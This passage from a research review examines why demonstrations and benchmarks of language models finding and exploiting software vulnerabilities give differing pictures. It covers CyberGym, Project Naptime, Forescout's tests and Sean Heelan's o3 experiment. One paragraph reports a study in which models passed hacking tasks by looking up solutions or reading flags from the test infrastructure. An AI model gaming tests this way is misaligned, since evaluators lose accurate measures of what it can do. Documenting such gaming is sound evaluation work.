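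Fort had acknowledged that the models saw the right function, often with hints, and that the models' results were an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replied that a good scaffold supplies this kind of context in ordinary use. It selects promising code, shows the model a small piece at a time and checks the answers. Anthropic's scaffold ranks files before it searches them.

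His argument is stronger for the short piece of code than for the hint. A scaffold can show a model every function in turn without knowing which one is flawed. AISLE asked about wraparound once, for the function where it mattered. A scaffold can ask the same question about every function, but that includes thousands where wraparound isn't a problem, and each of those could produce a false alarm.

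The company then built a scaffold to test the argument, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. In the first stage, a cheap model writes a short briefing on a file, covering details such as where outside data enters. In the second, a model uses the briefing to look for flaws. In the third, it re-examines each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the project for evidence. The scaffold treats every file the same way, so nobody has to choose a target.

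AISLE first tried the scaffold on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Six models, run three times each, found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the patched file, they wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs. This is much better than the 12 false alarms in the earlier test, but it counts only reports of that one flaw, not other false alarms in the same file. AISLE also built the scaffold after the flaw had become public, and wrote its prompts for memory errors in C and C++, which include this flaw.

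It then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest current model. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic checks. The team used stronger coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and several were real bugs. The FreeBSD maintainer responsible for the affected code confirmed one, and the team reported another, a memory error about 26 years old, to FreeBSD's security team. Running the models for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total.

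In the scan, a cheap model found real flaws without anyone pointing it to the right file, which answers the strongest version of the objection. The scan does not establish how many of the hundreds of reports were correct or how many flaws it missed. Fort acknowledges that no model detected certain OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier. For a detailed comparison, he chose the OpenSSL flaw that the models detected most reliably, so the results are a poor guide to how well the models detect the others. He does not report that the scaffold found the OpenBSD flaw from the Mythos announcement.

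clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside attempt to repeat the FreeBSD result by running the scaffold on about 50 files with two downloadable models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on those apparent misses.

### The same flaws in a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) varies the amount of code directly. Semgrep sells code-scanning products, so it too has a commercial interest in the result. It gave five models either the whole file or only the vulnerable function and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times for each combination. The table shows how many of the eight runs found the flaw. For FreeBSD, a run counted if the model named the right function as its main finding. For OpenBSD, the model also had to get at least two of three parts of the explanation right.

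| Model | FreeBSD: whole file | FreeBSD: function only | OpenBSD: whole file | OpenBSD: function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | at least 7 |

The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, never put the right function first when given the whole file. Its other results are harder to count, because several answers were empty, and one described the OpenBSD flaw correctly before concluding that the code was safe.

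The three leading models found the FreeBSD flaw every time they were shown the isolated function, with no description of what was wrong. Semgrep's conclusion that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is therefore too strong. But isolating the function clearly made the flaw easier to find. Even a whole file is a large hint, since somebody has already chosen it from thousands.

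Semgrep's results also look worse than AISLE's for the same model and file. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two of Semgrep's eight runs and all three of AISLE's. AISLE's scaffold provided a briefing and prompts about memory errors, while Semgrep used a simple request. AISLE also counted the flaw if it appeared anywhere among the reports, but Semgrep counted only the main finding. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs for Semgrep, but only after reporting something else.

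Extra code can reduce accuracy even when someone has chosen it for its relevance. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compares models' accuracy on single functions with and without context from related functions. With the added context, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% in one setting, and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell from 76% to 54% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy remained fairly stable. Weaker models seem to have trouble picking out what matters, even in context that an expert might expect to help.

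Tests on isolated code are a poor measure of how often a model would raise false alarms in a full project, because they omit most of the ordinary code in which it could raise them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier studies that extracted functions from around a known fix.

### Answers from the training data

A model may also succeed because it has seen the answer before. Test material can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. *OpenAnt* (2026) argues that well-known vulnerability benchmarks are probably in the training data of modern models, so high scores on them may come from memory.

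A model may have seen a benchmark in training without remembering its answers. AISLE's misleading Java program came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection that Fort thought was almost certainly in the training data, and many models got it wrong. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this more directly by giving three models only the name of each test case in the same benchmark and asking whether the code was vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper also tested an agent on five projects with flaws that appeared 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent scored 95.5% on F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that are reported).

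Other comparisons of old and new material gave similar results. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) found no measurable advantage from contamination on 834 samples of Linux kernel code. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities from before a model's cutoff. In CWE-bench, the 11 agents' scores on the 100 public tasks and the 150 secret ones differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and Opus 5.5 scored 67% on both.

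Contamination therefore does not explain most of the success in these tests. The tests are weaker evidence about demonstrations, which often feature famous vulnerabilities. A flaw with dozens of articles and several public exploits is probably easier for a model to memorize than one of hundreds of entries in a benchmark.

A cutoff date is also an imperfect safeguard. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) notes that research or exploits may circulate before a CVE appears, so a flaw with a later date may already be in the training data. Testing only on new flaws also leaves out older techniques that still work on many company networks. The paper suggests randomising names, passwords and file paths for each test run so that a memorised solution no longer works. When a model's maker does not disclose its training data, outsiders can only look for indirect signs of what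 it contains. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes a search of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, for material from PrimeVul, a popular vulnerability dataset. The search found none, but it could not rule out that private training sources contained the material.

### One malware classifier, two sets of files

Even without hints or isolated code, the choice of test cases can greatly change the result. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Project Ire, an agent that reverse engineers a program with decompilers and other tools to decide whether it is malicious. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results for two sets of files. Here precision and recall refer to malicious files instead of flaws.

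| Test files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows work with hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones from Windows Update. Microsoft's other automated tools had been unable to classify the hard files, which were waiting for a human expert. These files were also newer than the training data of the models behind Project Ire.

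The figures for the hard files imply that a little over half, or roughly 2,200, were malicious. Project Ire would have flagged about 570 of those and missed more than 1,600. On the public drivers, it missed only about one malicious file in six.

Neither result is the success rate for an ordinary file, because known malicious drivers are likely to be easier than average and the second set contains only files that other tools had failed on. The second set does match one practical use, reducing the number of files that experts have to examine. Even a recall of 0.26 could be valuable there, because each correct detection is one that Microsoft's other tools had not made.

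About nine in ten of the agent's detections were correct even on the hard files, so someone who saw only its detections would hardly notice the difference between the two sets. Microsoft's announcement includes two of the agent's reports, both on malicious programs that it classified correctly. One program hides deep inside Windows, and the other shuts down antivirus software. Reports like these show what the agent can work out about a file, but they leave out the malicious files it did not flag, which account for the entire drop in recall from 0.83 to 0.26.

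## Stronger systems: newer models, better tools and larger budgets

Microsoft tested the same agent on two sets of files, but demonstrations often use a newer model, better tools or a larger budget than any published evaluation. In those cases, the evaluation is more misleading than the demonstration. Its score may be accurate for an older or weaker system, but readers take it as a description of what language models can do now.

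### How evaluations fall behind

A team that chooses its models in January might finish testing in March, release a draft paper in June and publish the final version at a conference the following January. By then, every score in the paper describes a model at least a year old. A company can publish a demonstration within days of training a model, or before anyone outside the company can use it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it credited with finding 81 serious vulnerabilities in Firefox and writing 948 exploits for Linux. OpenAI at first gave access only to users it approved, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), so most outside researchers had to keep testing other models.

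How much this delay matters depends on how fast models improve. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, and the model in the evaluation is L months older than the one in the demonstration, the newer model should be ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). That factor is 2 when L equals d, and 4 when L is twice d.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates such a doubling time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled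 every 4.7 months since late 2024.

With a lag of 12 months, the factor is 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. If an evaluation used a model with a horizon of 16 minutes, a model a year further along the trend would manage tasks of about 94 minutes. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, for which published estimates differ. AISI itself estimated eight months in November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

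| Estimate | Doubling time | Factor after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

AISI's estimate rests on few models and few long tasks. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a 12-month growth factor between 5.3 and 7.6. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

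Whether the trend still holds is less certain. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the limits of its abilities.

The factor applies to the length of tasks, not to success rates. A model that solves 20% of a benchmark cannot improve its score sixfold. Its gain depends on how many tasks are too long for the old model but short enough for the new one. If nearly all of the benchmark's tasks take an expert five minutes, a much better model may score only slightly higher.

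The lag can be even longer for researchers who test only open-weight models, which anyone can download. When AISI compared them in 2026, the best of these trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The lag can also grow because one model name may cover several versions. AISI received a later checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training) of Mythos Preview, and this version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

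### From 20% to over 90% on the same test

*CyberGym* has been in use long enough to show how quickly a published score can become outdated. It consists of 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in 188 C and C++ projects. In the main task, the agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The testers run this input on both versions of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the patched version does not. An earlier study that *CyberGym* cites found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

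The benchmark has four levels of information:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code only |
| 1 (the main task) | The code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program was when it crashed |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and about 9% at level 1. Almost all published scores are for level 1, which tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw that somebody has already found. This task is much easier than the end-to-end setting of the later CyberGym-E2E.

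When the CyberGym benchmark appeared in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 17.9%. The researchers later got 22.0% from GPT-5 on a random sample of 300 tasks. The conference version of *CyberGym*, published in 2026, still gives the best result as about 20%. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, and several companies have since reported more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

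| Model | When reported | Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 2025 | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most $2 per task | October 2025 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | by February 2026 | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | early 2026 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 67% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| Best systems of several companies | later in 2026 | over 90% |

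Newer models account for only part of the rise, because the set-ups changed too. The original tests used OpenHands, a free scaffold for programming agents, and stopped each agent after 100 steps. To save money, the researchers turned off extended reasoning in most tests. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%, about a third of its score with high reasoning. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, which collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 39.4% with OpenHands and high reasoning, and at 60.2% with a scaffold called SageAgent and medium reasoning. These tests may have differed in other ways, such as budget. Still, GPT-5's published scores range from 7.7% to 60.2%, which covers most of the gap between the weakest systems of 2025 and Opus 4.6.

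Some low scores had little to do with security skill. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5% of the tasks, partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation from a user who wasn't there. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar success rates but solved largely different tasks. Counting every task that at least one of the four solved, the success rate was 18.4%, almost double the best single result.

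Agents with these low scores also found new vulnerabilities. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects without any description of a flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both models found. Someone who had read only about these finds would have expected a much higher score than 22.0%, which on its own might have made readers doubt that such a model could find a zero-day at all.

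*CyberGym* is now of little use for comparing the best systems. depthfirst, a company that builds AI security tools, examined some of the remaining failures and traced them to faults in the test, such as a description that did not match the patch. It argues that a rise from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skill. Contamination has also become harder to rule out. In the original study, four models each did about as well on flaws disclosed after their training data ended as on earlier ones. But the newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, so researchers cannot make that comparison for a model whose training data goes beyond that month.

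### Fifty models in 2025 and eight in 2026

Forescout, a network security company, repeated an evaluation after a year. In 2025, it tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models (underground models are those that criminals advertise to one another). The models had to find the vulnerability in a short piece of code in two tasks and write a working exploit in two others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, 48% of the models failed the first detection task and 55% failed the second. On the harder exploit task, 93% failed.

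A failure rate across 50 models is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform. Forescout's sample included many small and obscure models, and even in 2025 three commercial models helped to produce a reliable exploit. The detection tasks were also easy compared with finding flaws in real software. According to Forescout's 2025 report, each task involved only about 350 lines of code, and the researchers did not check how often the models reported nonexistent flaws.

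In 2026, all eight models that Forescout tested found both vulnerabilities. Four wrote the simpler exploit without help, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 wrote the harder one too. Forescout chose these models for their strength, so the results do not show that the failure rate for models in general fell from 55% to zero. Its comparison of successive models from the same maker is more informative. Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen failed both detection tasks in 2025, and their successors passed both.

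The set-up had also changed. In 2025, a researcher typed prompts into a chat and carried out the model's instructions, while in 2026 the models worked as agents with access to a terminal and analysis tools. Tool access did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced the harder exploit in 2025 with a researcher's help, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce it alone. Forescout saw the model drift from its plan after small mistakes in commands and eventually abandon it, and suspects that the researcher's corrections had prevented this in 2025.

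Forescout added a more realistic task in 2026, using an old version of OpenNDS, the software behind many Wi-Fi login pages. The company already knew of serious flaws in it, and removed several vulnerable functions that were too easy to find. Each of the eight models had five runs to find a flaw that would let an attacker execute commands on the device. Only five of the 40 runs succeeded, three by Opus 4.6 and one each by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. One of the Opus 4.6 runs found a flaw that Forescout's experts had missed and that was still present in the latest version. That run alone would have made an impressive demonstration, but the same model reported a false vulnerability in two of its other four runs.

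### How Project Naptime changed the scores

Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) included tests of finding and exploiting memory flaws in short generated programs. It concluded that none of the models did very well and that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model saw a whole source file and had to reply at once with an input that would break the program. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

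Glazunov and Brand ran the same tests with Project Naptime, a scaffold that gave models the tools a human researcher would use. A code browser showed where each function in the program was defined and used. The model could run Python scripts, for example to convert numbers or build an input, and could examine the program in a debugger while it ran. When the model reported success, the scaffold checked the result. The model could make up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

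The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. These increases combine the effects of several changes, which GPT-4 Turbo's results help to separate. The last column gives its scores after Glazunov and Brand fixed a fault in the memory tests.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, fault fixed |
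|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with a sanitizer | not tested | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with sanitizer) | 0.32 (with sanitizer) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, Naptime made the largest difference. Repeating the original prompt 20 times raised the score only to 0.20, all from partial successes in which the model happened to find an input of roughly the right length. A single attempt with tools scored 0.71.

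On the memory tests, adding the sanitizer alone doubled the score from 0.16 to 0.32. Without it, the grader would count a failure when a model triggered a real memory error that did not crash the program. Naptime helped little on a single attempt but much more over 20 attempts.

The fault made the tests too easy. Many of the programs contained a check that deliberately stopped them when they read an unexpected character, so a model could "crash" them by typing almost anything, without finding the memory flaw. Removing the check reduced GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. Although the original benchmark's set-up understated the models' skill, its grading overstated it, and Naptime's headline score of 0.76 was partly inflated as a result.

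Even the prompt's wording mattered. The original prompt did not tell the model to look for a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash's 20-attempt score on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The Google researchers who built Naptime were cautious about what the higher scores meant. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing input, whereas security researchers spend much of their time deciding where to look. They thought models still needed to improve substantially to make a real difference to a security researcher's daily work. Google later developed Naptime into the Big Sleep agent.

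A scaffold does not need to be elaborate. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested simple agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles aimed mainly at secondary school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) compares three designs. The first had ten attempts of ten steps each. The second had five attempts and alternated between reasoning and running commands, and the third did the same but also made a plan. Palisade reported a success rate of 95%, compared with 29% and 72% in two earlier studies. Those studies used other models and scaffolds, so the agents' simple design does not account for the whole difference, but the result does show that researchers had been underestimating what models available in 2024 could do.

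A scaffold can also narrow what a model finds. Forescout ran RAPTOR, an open-source scaffold for security research, on the latest version of OpenNDS. The run uncovered two new vulnerabilities but missed the one that Opus 4.6 had found with a simple prompt. RAPTOR starts from the alerts of two conventional code scanners, and the missed vulnerability lay on a path they cannot follow, where data passes from a C program into the command scripts it calls.

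### Budgets and repeated attempts

A larger budget lets an agent take more steps in one attempt or make more attempts, and extra attempts can raise its score considerably. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on *CyberGym* under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per vulnerability. Without the limit and with 30 attempts at each task, it reproduced the flaw in 66.7% of programs, at about $45 per task. Opus 4.6 later scored almost the same with one attempt.

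Which of the two results matters more depends on the purpose. The best of 30 attempts is more relevant to an attacker, who can keep whichever input crashes the program. If nobody can easily check which attempt succeeded, sorting through 29 wrong answers may take more effort than the right one is worth.

More attempts also help less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. Sonnet 4.5 found a previously unknown vulnerability in 5% of projects with one attempt, and Anthropic reports just over 33% with 30 attempts. If every project offered the same 5% chance each time, 30 attempts would succeed in about 79% of projects (1 − 0.95^30). Some projects must therefore be much easier than others, and for the hardest ones another 30 attempts may find little.

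Using a newer model can improve results more than giving an older one repeated attempts. On Cybench, another collection of capture-the-flag tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had a higher success rate with one attempt than Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, had with ten.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time horizon tests so that results are comparable across models and some tasks remain difficult enough to measure, but it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 failed at least some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved it every time without the limit. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would keep improving with more. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

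The ranking of two models can depend on the budget they are given. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's results on two exploit benchmarks. Opus 5 was close to the more specialised Mythos 5 when the models had two hours per task, but fell behind when they had six. A tester who allowed only two hours per task would have concluded that the models were about equal at writing exploits.

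Other limits are harder to compare. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on realistic networks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application, 500 for moving through the network afterwards, and two hours for either. One step can be a short command or a long script, so an agent that combines several commands does more within the same step limit. Most models ran in their own makers' scaffolds, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the differences between models may come from the scaffolds.

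*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures the effect of budget by checking which completed runs would already have succeeded when they reached each lower spending limit. This avoids mixing the effect of budget with luck, as comparing separate sets of runs at $1 and $5 would. The method's weakness is that an agent told it had only $1 might have worked differently from the start.

On Cybench, success rose with both money and tokens, though much more for some models than others. The researchers also tested defence using BOTS v1, a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks by searching logs. Extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its competitors. Agents that kept spending had often already missed the key piece of information, and they ran more searches without going back for it. A larger budget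 would therefore not necessarily raise every low score.

### Refusals, broken environments and cheating

A model may also fail because its maker has trained it to refuse. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks, although it had done well at exploiting web applications in OpenAI's own test. Forescout recorded these refusals separately from other failures, but in a test that reports only a success rate, they would look like a lack of skill.

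To avoid this, *ExploitGym*, which asks agents to turn crashes into working exploits, disables the models' safeguards in its main tests. This measures what a model could do for its maker, for trusted partners or for anyone who had bypassed the safeguards. An ordinary customer would often get less. An outsider who tries to repeat an AI company's demonstration through the public product can therefore get a different result, even with the same model.

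Old software also causes practical problems. Many vulnerabilities in public collections come from programs that ran on systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, a decade-old version of Linux that current agents need extra work to run on. Shi and colleagues had to rebuild these programs in newer environments for CyberGym-E2E. If testers skip this step, an agent may fail because a program won't build or a tool is missing.

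Public tests can also overstate the skill of newer models, which are better at finding shortcuts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In the other passes, they searched the web for published solutions, read the flag from a file in the test's own infrastructure or used a similar trick. A strict warning reduced the cheating but did not stop it. Reading the flag from a badly protected test system takes some hacking skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

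### Separating the model from the set-up

When a new system succeeds where an old one failed, researchers can find out why by changing one thing at a time. They can run the old evaluation on the new model, with the original tools and budget, to see what the model contributes. To check whether the demonstration needed the new model, they can run its task on the old model with the new tools and budget.

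Two tests are often not enough, because the effects of a model and a scaffold don't simply add up. Project Naptime's buffer overflow tests provide all four combinations for two OpenAI models, with one attempt each:

| Model | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 |

With the original prompt, switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo raised the score by 0.01. Using the Naptime scaffold with GPT-3.5 Turbo raised it by 0.03, and making both changes raised it by 0.70. Testing either change alone would have suggested that it hardly mattered. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tools together to benefit from Naptime, and the weaker models could not do this reliably.

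A later model may also no longer need the scaffold. Anthropic tested two of its models on a simulation of the attack on Equifax, a credit agency that lost the personal data of well over 100 million people in 2017. Claude Sonnet 3.5 misdiagnosed the situation and gave up when it had only an ordinary command line, but it succeeded with Incalmo, a toolkit that handles the technical details of an attack. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with the command line alone in some trials. A demonstration of Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit would have been an early sign of what a later model could do without it.

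AISI's Zero Energy test provides the clearest recent comparison of model versions. It is a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the safeguards on all three models, so refusals do not explain the difference. An evaluation that stopped at GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported a success rate of zero, which a reader could easily have taken as a limit on what language models could do.

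Anyone who tests an old model on a well-known vulnerability has to keep the model from looking up or remembering the answer, and give it the same budget as the original search. If a new model found the flaw on its thousandth run and the old model gets only five runs, the old model's failure is no evidence that the new one is better.

Outside a controlled test, budgets are often unknown. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, whose arrival coincided with a sharp rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic and its partners had also greatly increased their spending on searching for them. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in writing exploits was large and real, but that the spending made it unclear how much better the models were at finding vulnerabilities. Measuring that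 improvement would require giving an older model the same budget and the same programs to search.

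## Expert steering before, during and after the model's work

How skillfully a human steers the model can also affect the result, making the model look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Where a human can contribute

Suppose a researcher wants a model to find vulnerabilities in a file-sharing server. She can help at six points.

| Contribution | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | She picks this server because it has had serious flaws before |
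| Selecting code | She gives the model only the functions that handle logins |
| Writing the prompt | She explains how the server works and asks for one type of flaw |
| Building the scaffold | She adds a tool that checks whether an input crashes the server |
| Intervening | She tells the agent to drop an approach that isn't working |
| Recognising the good output | She reads 50 reports and sees that one of them is right |

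After doing all this, she can truthfully write that the model found the flaw, because the model was the first to describe it. But a reader may assume the model did the whole job. The omission need not be deliberate. An expert may hardly notice that picking the right part of a program took skill, and a short announcement has little room for details.

One example is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a 2026 Linux vulnerability that let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of most Linux machines. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the web page that announced it, credits the discovery to Xint Code, an AI tool for auditing software. It describes about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptographic code with "one operator prompt, no harnessing", and refers readers to a separate article for the prompt. Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* adds that, before the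 scan, the researcher Taeyang Lee had drawn on his experience of kernel hacking competitions and noticed that two Linux features together gave ordinary users a route into the cryptographic code. He then pointed the tool at that code. The two accounts are compatible, but the hour of scanning does not include Lee's work in deciding where to scan.

### How Sean Heelan found a Linux flaw with o3

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which documents nearly all of his steering. The flaw was a zero-day in ksmbd, a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's o3 had no tools or scaffold, so it could only read the text Heelan sent and reply.

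Heelan had already found another vulnerability while auditing ksmbd by hand, and he used it to test o3. The vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then continues to use it. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker has chosen. When a logged-in client logged in again, ksmbd released its record of the user. This was safe only if ksmbd then replaced the record or never used it again, but an attacker could prevent the replacement and still make the server use the old record.

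Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated tool, so he looked for a rule that such a tool could use to select code. He took the function that handles login requests and followed its function calls to a depth of three. He then added the code that receives requests and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines. A tool could apply this rule automatically, but Heelan used his knowledge of the flaw to set the depth. He chose three because that was enough to include everything needed to understand the flaw.

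In his prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws and explained what ksmbd does, how it is organised and what an attacker could be expected to control. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether these instructions helped, and compared writing them to "saying a prayer".

He then repeated the experiment with the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines in all.

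| Model | Code in the prompt | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

For o3 on the shorter code, Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no flaw and 28 false reports. With the eight successes, these add up to 102 rather than 100, perhaps because a few runs produced more than one report. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7 may be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

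Code selection had a large effect. With 12,000 lines instead of 3,300, o3 succeeded an eighth as often and read almost four times as much text in each run, so it read roughly 30 times as much text per success. That figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single success. But a narrow selection can also miss vulnerabilities. The 3,300 lines handled logging in, and the new vulnerability was in the code for logging off.

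Heelan found a report of this new flaw while reading the output of the 12,000-line runs. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections share one session. If a client logs off on one connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish and then releases the user record, even though the other connection may still be using it.

Heelan was unusually well placed to recognise that this report was correct, because he had found a similar flaw himself and had already used session sharing to reach an earlier vulnerability in ksmbd. He put the signal-to-noise ratio among all the reports at about 1 to 50, compared with eight correct and 28 false reports in the first experiment. Someone who did not know ksmbd would have needed much longer to find the correct report, and might have dismissed it.

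Even so, Heelan had not given o3 the answer. He had been studying this code and did not know about the flaw, and nothing in his prompt pointed to the logoff function. His own fix for the earlier flaw was to mark the user record as gone immediately after releasing it, but he realised from o3's report that another connection could still use the record between the two steps. He went back to the first experiment and found that some of o3's reports had already described this problem, though others had proposed the same inadequate fix.

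A reader of Heelan's blog objected that Heelan, not o3, had discovered the vulnerability when he reviewed output from a test of a closely related flaw. Heelan answered that he found it most useful to think of a language model as something like a fuzzer. It can produce 99% nonsense and still be valuable if there is a way to check the results. In this experiment, an expert checked the results by reading them.

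Heelan disclosed all of this, but such details are easily lost in retelling. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI security, repeats the 1 to 50 ratio and the statement that he used no scaffolding, agents or tools. Its brief summary omits that he selected the code, explained ksmbd and named the type of flaw, so a reader could easily take "no scaffolding" to mean that the model had no help.

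### Replacing the expert reader with an automatic check

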